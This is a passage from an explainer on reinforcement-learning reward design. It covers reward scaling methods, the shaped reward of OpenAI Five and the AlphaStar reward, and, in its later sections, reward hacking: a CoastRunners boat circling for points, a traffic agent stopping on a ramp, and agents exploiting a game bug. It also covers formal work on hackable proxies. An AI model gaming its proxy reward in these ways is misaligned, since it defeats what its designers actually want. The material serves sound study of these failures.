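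| Raw rewards with Pop-Art | Less than two, from about 1 to 20 |

With raw rewards and no normalisation, any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others.

The effect on scores was less uniform. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points. The mean difference was 34 points because scores rose very sharply in a few games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. Scores also rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher, and in Frostbite they went from under half the human level to nearly human level.

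Scores fell substantially with Pop-Art in Video Pinball, Star Gunner and Time Pilot. In Time Pilot, the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, while the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which earned many points and opened the next level. The clipped agent's more cautious style scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping had partly hidden the effect of this short horizon by removing the large, immediate reward that drew the Pop-Art agent to the mothership.

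### One network for 57 games

Differences in scale do more damage when one network has to learn all the games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, studied this with IMPALA, an actor-critic system, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. The value estimate $v$ serves as a baseline, and the policy update is proportional to

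$$(G - v)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The term $G - v$ is an estimate of the advantage. If one game pays 1,000 times as many points as another, its updates are about 1,000 times larger, and the shared network mostly learns that game.

Hessel and colleagues kept a separate mean and standard deviation for each game and used them to normalise both the value update and the policy update. During play, the agent was not given the game's name, so it had to recognise the game from the screen. The table gives the median score across the 57 games, as a percentage of human performance.

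| Agent | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With raw rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to fully explain this, because Hessel and colleagues trained 24 copies of each agent in parallel and adjusted the learning rate and other settings during training. Pop-Art also needed a separate value output for each game, but adding those outputs to IMPALA without the normalisation made its results slightly worse.

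Pop-Art nearly doubled the median score even when the rewards were clipped. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, and an agent collects more of them as it gets better at a game. With unclipped rewards, the running mean of the returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never exceeded 15 in Bowling. Language-model training later used a related idea, normalising rewards within a group of attempts at the same task.

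### Squashing, and rewards that grow during a game

Another remedy is to compress large values and leave small ones almost unchanged. Pohlen and colleagues proposed a squashing function for this in 2018, which Dann and Thangarajah describe:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + \epsilon x$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Leaving out the $\epsilon$ term, a value of 1,600 becomes 39 and a value of 25 becomes 4.1. The larger value is still larger, which clipping would not guarantee, but the ratio between them falls from 64 to about 9.5. The network learns squashed action values $\tilde{Q}$. To form a new target, the algorithm converts the next state's value back to points, adds the reward and squashes the result:

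$$\tilde{y} = h\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(\tilde{Q}(s',a')\big)\right)$$

When outcomes are random, squashing can make the agent averse to risk, even if the designer wants the highest average score. Suppose one action leads to 10,000 points half the time and to nothing otherwise, while another always leads to 4,000. The first averages 5,000 points, but the network learns the average of the squashed outcomes, which is about 49.5 for the first action and 62.3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

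The theory is also weaker than for ordinary Q-learning. Pohlen and colleagues proved that the updates converge if the discount factor is below a limit set by the steepest slopes of $h$ and its inverse. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that limit is about 0.002, far below any discount factor used in practice. The evidence for squashing is therefore mainly experimental. They found that it did significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, and it became the usual way of learning from raw Atari scores.

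Pop-Art and squashing were meant for reward differences between games, and Dann and Thangarajah found that both struggle when rewards grow within a single game. They built a test called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the agent has scored 10 points. Pop-Art made almost no progress beyond Pong. Once the agent began to reach Atlantis, the large returns raised $\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma$ reduced the learning signal from Pong to almost nothing. The agent then played Pong worse and could no longer reach the large rewards. Squashing made some progress in Atlantis. In easier versions of the test, it coped when rewards grew about 100-fold, while Pop-Art learned reliably only when they grew about 10-fold.

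Spectral DQN splits each reward into several parts, each between −1 and 1, and learns a separate value for each part. The parts correspond to buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which the reward fills in order. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 87.5% of the third, giving (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). Multiplying each part by the width of its bucket and adding the results gives back 6.5, so no information is lost as long as there are enough buckets. The algorithm can then give small and large rewards similar weight in training without changing their values when it chooses an action.

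Spectral DQN scored much higher than the other two methods in Ponglantis. It also learned to beat the computer opponent in a version of Pong where rewards doubled with each point the agent scored, while both other methods failed. On six ordinary Atari games its lead was smaller, and squashing beat it in Centipede. Rewards that grow this sharply may be rare in Atari, but they are natural in investing, where an agent has to do well with little money before it can make or lose large sums.

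### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues looked for a scale that a program could compute from the rewards alone, with no settings to tune. Their method divides each prediction error by $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R] + \operatorname{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

$R$ is the reward on a step and $G$ is the return from that step. The discount factor has a variance because it is zero in the formula on the last step of an episode, after which no rewards follow.

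The second term matters when the rewards hardly vary. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of −5 on each, with no discounting. The rewards have zero variance, so they can't be divided by their standard deviation. But the returns range from −5 to −500 depending on how many steps remain, and the network has to learn all of them. Here $\operatorname{Var}[\gamma]$ is 0.0099 and the average squared return is about 84,600, which gives a $\sigma$ of about 29.

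In the Atari game Skiing, every step gives a large negative reward, and the resulting values can be hard to learn. Neural networks usually start with predictions close to zero, and in Skiing the average prediction took up to 500 million frames to become accurate. When Schaul and colleagues instead started the network's output at the average return, the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, a leading Atari agent of 2020. They ran only three trials per setting and called the result preliminary, but it is consistent with Naik and colleagues' finding that a large constant in the values slows learning.

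Across all 57 games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent that learned one set of values. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mostly to Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients. Scaling helped when one network learned ten sets of values, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 and either clipped or raw rewards. The losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors. With scaling, the ten-value agent did much better than the ordinary one, which it had not outperformed without scaling. The comparison used only one run per game, but the gain appeared in both the mean and the median. This is useful for long-horizon goals because scaling lets a network learn about near and distant rewards together without the distant ones dominating its updates.

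Return-based scaling sets its scale from everything the agent has seen so far, whereas Pop-Art follows recent targets. In Asterix, the six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, and the agent receives this as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's statistics jumped after these events and its performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. However, return-based scaling adjusts more slowly when the typical size of rewards changes.

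### When scale changes the best policy

In all these experiments, multiplying every raw reward by the same number would have changed only how well the agent learned. This is no longer true if the agent also maximises something that the multiplication leaves untouched. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm from 2018, adds a bonus for varied actions so that the agent keeps exploring. It maximises

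$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the bonus, not the step size.

For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Suppose a good action earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and $\alpha = 1$.

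| Rewards multiplied by | Best probability of the good action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

These policies are optimal, so further training would not bring them closer together. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\alpha$ by 10. A designer who changes the units of the reward therefore has to change the weight of the bonus too. A later version of soft actor-critic adjusts this weight during training to keep the entropy near a chosen level.

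The same applies to a fixed bonus for exploring or a fixed penalty for using energy. Normalising the policy update, as Hessel and colleagues did, makes the trade-off between points and entropy similar from game to game, but the trade-off then changes whenever $\sigma$ does. Schaul and colleagues expected their scaling to make such trade-offs easier to tune, but they did not test this because their agent had no such bonus.

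### DreamerV3 and the tests of 2026

More recent systems combine several of these remedies. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2025) learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It compresses the quantities it predicts with a logarithmic function, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$. For the policy update, it divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that gap is larger than 1. It doesn't enlarge small returns, because doing so could also enlarge noise when rewards are sparse. The weight of its entropy bonus is fixed, so the bonus can still outweigh very small rewards.

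A September 2026 test in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in Pop-Art. Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch, a small game of catching a falling ball, by 0.001, 1 or 1,000, and trained A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, with and without Pop-Art. The table shows scores averaged over the middle half of 12 runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

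| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art completely fixed the failure with large rewards but did not help with small ones. Luo ruled out one explanation, that a minimum value set for $\sigma$ had blocked the normalisation. The cause is still unknown, but it may be the entropy bonus, which Luo did not test. A2C gave the bonus a weight of 0.01, while with rewards multiplied by 0.001, perfect play earned only 0.00175 more per episode than random play. If Pop-Art normalised the value estimates but not the policy update, the bonus would have outweighed the reward.

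Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule produced by an automated search in 2025. It squashes values with the function of Pohlen and colleagues and carries a memory from one update to the next. With the memory working, it scored above 0.8 in Catch at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, it reached that level only at multipliers of 1 and above, even with the squashing still in place. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, it fell short at the smallest multipliers even with the memory working.

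Small rewards caused failures in a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway as well as in Catch. Multiplying Freeway's rewards by 0.1 cut A2C's performance to less than 1% of its usual level, while multiplying them by 10 left it about the same. These results come from small games and a single researcher, but they suggest that scaling all rewards down is not a safe default for a designer worried about instability.

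## Dota 2: a hand-weighted reward for a 45-minute match

OpenAI Five, a program from the AI company OpenAI, learned the video game Dota 2 from a shaped reward and beat the world champions in April 2019. A match lasts about 45 minutes and a win comes only at the end, so its designers also rewarded gold, kills, damaged buildings and other signs of progress, with weights they chose by hand. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the full reward and the corrections OpenAI made to it.

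In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, and the match ends when one team destroys the other's main building, the ancient. Computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base along three paths, or lanes. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and grow much stronger over the match.

The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so each hero made about 20,000 decisions in a match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The program learned by self-play, with 80% of its training matches against its current version and 20% against older ones. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much one update can change the policy.

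### The weights

The table gives the main rewards. A team reward goes in full to each of the five heroes.

| Event | Reward | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Team |
| Taking the ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, plus the gold and experience | Hero |
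| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | Hero |

A kill has a weight of −0.6 because it also brings so much gold and experience that the designers wanted to reduce the total reward, which stays positive. The reward for health is curved so that damage matters more when a hero is close to death. Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward comes gradually as the building loses health, and one-third comes when it falls.

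The OpenAI team set these weights at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game. It made only minor changes later, mostly when a new version of Dota 2 came out.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but state that its guarantee does not apply. The gold reward shows why, since a hero receives reward for gaining gold but loses no reward when it spends or loses that gold, just as the simulated bicycle lost nothing for riding away from its goal. So a policy could, in principle, score well by collecting gold and never finishing the match.

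### Three corrections

The first correction subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a team gains only by doing better than its opponent. If every hero on both sides gains 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, which totals zero. Without the subtraction, two copies of the same policy could both gain reward from a long, peaceful match. Even with the correction, a team that is ahead could gain by drawing the match out, because it collects gold faster than the other side.

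The second correction shrinks rewards as the match goes on. Heroes late in a match can kill many creeps with one stroke, so late play produces far more reward than early play, and the learner would concentrate on it. This is the problem of rewards that grow within a game, which defeated Pop-Art in the Atari tests. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

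where $T$ is the number of minutes since the match began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45. This also raises the relative value of winning. A barracks has a larger weight than a win, but destroying one after 30 minutes earns only 1.3, while a win earns 5 at any time. A leading team therefore has less to gain from delay.

The third correction, which OpenAI called team spirit, controls how much the heroes share their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

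$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing. At $\tau = 0.3$, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. At $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$, because the team wins or loses together. But it makes credit assignment harder, since each hero's reward then depends on what four others did. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small experiments, no sharing worked best at the beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

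The order of such changes can matter. When OpenAI later retrained the program from scratch, an item called Divine Rapier made it play worse. The item falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. The original run had introduced the item only after $\tau$ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when heroes shared less of their reward, the item made each hero's reward too erratic for the network to predict.

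### Raising the horizon from one minute to fourteen

OpenAI also raised the discount factor $\gamma$ during training, which lengthened the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes). Each step covered 0.133 seconds of play. The table shows how much a reward counts at the horizons used in the project.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | 45 minutes away |
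|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Even with a discount horizon of 14 minutes, the reward of 5 for a win 45 minutes away is worth only 0.2 at the start of the match. With full sharing, each hero gets the same reward from about 170 units of gold the team collects in the first minute. OpenAI Five's opening moves therefore depended almost entirely on the shaped rewards. The frequently quoted range of 46 seconds to five minutes comes from a post about an earlier version (OpenAI, 2018) and refers to half-lives, the time in which a reward loses half its weight.

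The program could learn from a decision in less than 14 minutes because the machines that played the training matches sent off their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. At the end of each piece, the network's own value estimate stood in for the rewards still to come. A longer horizon helps only if those estimates are good, which is one reason to begin with a short horizon.

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon, continued its training at several other horizons, and measured how often each new version beat the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished towards the end. The test started from a skilled agent, so it doesn't show that an untrained agent would learn well with a long horizon. The last increase also seems to have been unnecessary, since the retrained program never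 used a horizon longer than 6 minutes and won more than 98% of its matches against the final OpenAI Five.

### Results against people

OpenAI Five lost both its matches against professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 matches. That figure includes 3,140 matches that human players abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, and lost to 29 teams.

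These matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units. The heroes bought items according to hand-written rules. The results still show that a hand-weighted reward can produce play at the highest level over 20,000 steps.

### Training on win or loss alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the reward depended only on whether the agent won or lost. They raised the horizon to one hour because, with a 3-minute horizon, most actions in the match would have received little credit for the result. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. On their rating scale, random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of matches. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. It played the opening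 poorly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the match, when the reward was close.

An agent trained only on wins and losses needed much more experience than one trained on the shaped reward. OpenAI had seen the same in a simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2, where training on wins and losses was about ten times slower and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best shaped version. Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. Their experiment supports the claim that these rewards speed up training, but it was far too small to show how a full-sized run on wins and losses would have compared in final strength.

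### Winning as a check on the reward

OpenAI Five's results are weaker evidence for hand-weighted rewards in general than they seem, because its designers could measure the true objective exactly. They regularly tested the latest version against a fixed set of opponents and rated it by who won. If a change to the reward made the program collect more gold but win less often, its rating would fall.

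The program could get better at winning without its shaped reward rising. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the program win about 55% of matches against its unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

At another stage, the five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. In response, OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane. The penalty for 33 seconds was about as large as the reward for a win. A later test, made possible by the ratings, found that the penalty had made little difference, so the designers' remedy was probably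 wrong, or at least unnecessary.

The check missed a bug that gave the program a large penalty for reaching level 25, which heroes reach only late in a match. OpenAI reported that the program had beaten good amateur teams with the bug present. In *jsevillamol's shortform*, the forum commenter jsevillamol offered this as evidence, though "hardly conclusive", against the view that optimisation magnifies small errors in a goal. The evidence is thin because the penalty may have affected few matches, and in self-play it applied equally to both sides. OpenAI also fixed the bug together with others, so its separate effect is unknown.

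The designers needed a measure of winning during development as well as for the final test. They could not have used the reward to choose the horizon, because a longer horizon changes the size of every return. They also could not have judged progress by the average reward in self-play, because the first correction makes the ten heroes' rewards add up to zero however well the program plays. For a goal such as "drive well", the designer has to make the same choices about weights, sharing and horizon without an exact count of successes to judge them by.

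### AlphaStar: win or loss, with human examples

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, another long strategy game, with a much simpler main reward. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Their paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes OpenAI Five's rewards as "handcrafted".

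AlphaStar got its guidance from human play instead. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating policy. In some games it also received extra rewards for constructing units and buildings in an order taken from a human game. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

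Vinyals and colleagues tested how much this mattered in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of the game's factions. The results below are Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A program that never acts is rated 0.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Win or loss, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then win or loss | 1,020 |
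| The same, with the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that started from imitation of human play added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent close to human habits. Strong strategies in StarCraft II can require thousands of correct steps in sequence, and an agent that drifts from them is unlikely to find them again by chance. AlphaStar avoided hand-chosen weights for gold or kills, but it needed a large store of expert games, and its extra rewards still favoured playing as humans do.

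### Shaping in games and drone racing since 2025

The need for shaping depends on the computing available, as work on the online strategy game Generals.io shows. Two players expand their armies across a grid, mostly out of each other's sight, and try to capture the opposing general. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained an agent on human games, then added potential-based shaping to the reward for winning because matches were long and their hardware was limited. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its matches against an unshaped one, which had become too aggressive.

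*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that reached superhuman play with no human games and a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its training matches averaged about 730 turns, far fewer than the 20,000 steps of a Dota 2 match, and a very fast simulator let it gather experience quickly.

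Straka and colleagues compared shaped and unshaped rewards directly, with four training runs each. The shaped runs led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48, when the best unshaped run had passed two of the shaped ones. They expect the gap to shrink further with more training, but the comparison ended at 48 hours. Their final agent trained on about ten times as much experience.

Even so, the plain reward was not enough at the start, because an untrained agent almost never captures a general that is 17 or more steps away. Training therefore began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. The distance grew in five stages, each time the agent could win at least 60% of its matches against random play. This sequence of easier tasks, called a curriculum, can partly replace shaping without adding anything to the reward, though the designer still has to know what makes the task easier.

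In robotics, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) replaced the usual drone-racing reward for progress towards the next gate with 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 per lap and one that trails throughout earns 30. The reward still included small penalties for crashes and sharp turning, so it was not purely for winning.

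Drones trained this way in simulation did better than those trained with the progress reward, especially with obstacles on the track, and their skills carried over more reliably to real drones. The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the progress reward penalised this. When a drone trained alone, the same sparse rewards did not reliably beat the progress reward. The opponent seems to have been essential, perhaps because a rival that improves at the same pace keeps the lead within reach, so each drone can still gain by flying faster.

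## A boat race scored by targets: points in place of the goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they had already included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the agent's reward.

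The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It did not finish the race, and it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' scores and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

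OpenAI presented this as the failure of an imperfect proxy. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) later described it as a failure of shaping, in which the reward for hitting targets was not potential-based and so changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

The two explanations suggest different repairs. A potential-based version of the targets would make the points from each full circle cancel out, as in the bicycle example. But the score, as OpenAI describes it, had no separate reward for finishing, so repairing the targets would have left the boat with no incentive to race. OpenAI's explanation therefore fits the case better, though DeepMind's explains why the boat failed by going in a loop.

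Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the loop is a failure only for someone who wants the boat to race. For someone testing a learning algorithm, a high score is a good result however the agent gets it. A weaker algorithm might have stayed closer to the intended route because it never learned to time the targets, so a correct reward can matter more as algorithms improve.

OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or asking people to rate its episodes. It thought even a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling, but did not report testing this.

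### When circling beats finishing

Delay, discounting and the size of rewards together determine whether finishing a race is worth more than collecting points along the way. Suppose a race lasts 1,000 steps. A boat that heads straight for the finish hits no targets, arrives on the last step and earns 100. A boat that circles in a lagoon earns 1 every five steps. The table shows what each strategy is worth at the start, and how large the finishing bonus would have to be for finishing to be worth more than circling.

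| Discount factor | Finishing | Circling | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9999 | 90 | 190 | 210 |
| 0.999 | 37 | 126 | 343 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 19.6 | about 450,000 |

Circling gets more reward than finishing at every discount factor in the table. Heavier discounting widens the gap because the targets give reward throughout the race, while the finish gives it only at the end. Circling still wins without a discount because 200 small rewards add up to more than one large one.

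Discounting makes a boat ignore a distant finish, but it also makes the boat hurry towards a near one. At a discount factor of 0.99, a boat 100 steps from the finish does better by finishing, which is worth 37, than by circling, which is worth at most 19.6. Finishing stays ahead up to a distance of 163 steps. Without discounting, the same boat would do best by circling for 900 steps and then finishing at the last moment, for a total of 280.

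Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change this. Clipping them, as DQN did, would make finishing worth no more than hitting a single target. Raising the bonus to 450,000 would risk the instability seen in the Atari games. A simpler fix is to reward each target only once, so that after hitting three targets the boat would have nothing more to gain in the lagoon.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more general version of this problem and lists the boat race as a known case. In its example, an agent passes through an intermediate goal to reach a final goal with a large reward, then has to wait a long time before trying again. Staying at the intermediate goal has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

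Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100 and each round trip takes 100 steps, so the agent averages about 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 per step at the intermediate goal, an agent that stays there receives five times as much as one that completes the trip. Marklund and colleagues compare average rewards without discounting, so a longer horizon would not help. The mistake is serious when the agent can rarely revisit the final goal but can stay at the intermediate one indefinitely. They proved this only for their small example and expect it to hold more widely.

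### When two rewards disagree

The boat race is an example of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The same problem can arise when test suites stand in for working software or reward models stand in for human judgement.

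Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from it. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In CoastRunners, finishing and circling are such a pair, since circling has the higher score and finishing is what the designers wanted. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an improvement in the proxy can never make the true return worse. A tie under one of the rewards is allowed.

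Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses the order of two choices.

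This holds only if the robot's choices involve no chance. One robot might always clean just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. Under the proxy, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.9. Under the true reward, the first earns 1 and the second earns 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but a reward and its double are also unhackable, because they rank policies the same way.

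The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture that picks the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise can match any return in between. Suppose another policy has the same return as the 60% mixture under one reward and the 40% mixture under the other. The 50% mixture is then worse than this policy under the first reward and better under the second, so the pair is hackable, which is a contradiction. The same happens whenever the two percentages differ, so every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, and both rank all policies in the same order.

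Policies without memory can't depend on the result of an earlier coin toss, so the argument for them is different. The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected number of discounted visits. For a given reward, visit counts with the same return therefore lie along a straight line, with better ones on one side and worse ones on the other. If the lines of two rewards run at different angles, there is always a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

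The result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies whose return is within a small margin of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, including the set of all deterministic policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This is of limited use to a designer, who still has to find that second reward, and many training methods work with stochastic policies anyway.

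The definition of unhackability is strict because it covers every pair of policies, whereas with a perfect optimiser it would be enough for the best policies under the proxy to be good. It also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and give the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. Doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but the agent is very unlikely to discover this behaviour while learning to wash dishes.

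### More capable agents and sudden drops

Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces a harmful policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The table groups the proxies by kind.

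| Kind of error | Example from traffic | True reward fell in |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong quantity for the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged.

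Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 and the average rises to 23.75, but the person in the stopped car never gets to work. The smaller agents did not show a milder version of this behaviour, so a designer who watched only them would have had little warning.

Other kinds of capability besides network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

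Some faulty proxies worked, as in another version of Riverraid, where the agent was rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without shooting or making progress.

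Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues made health risk the proxy and the patient's expected cost the true reward. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many patients would still call that a success. A later study of the same simulator made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

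Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary proxies fail. The experiments do show that correlation is weak protection against reward hacking. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even in the trained agents, and reward hacking still occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

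### What the reward leaves out

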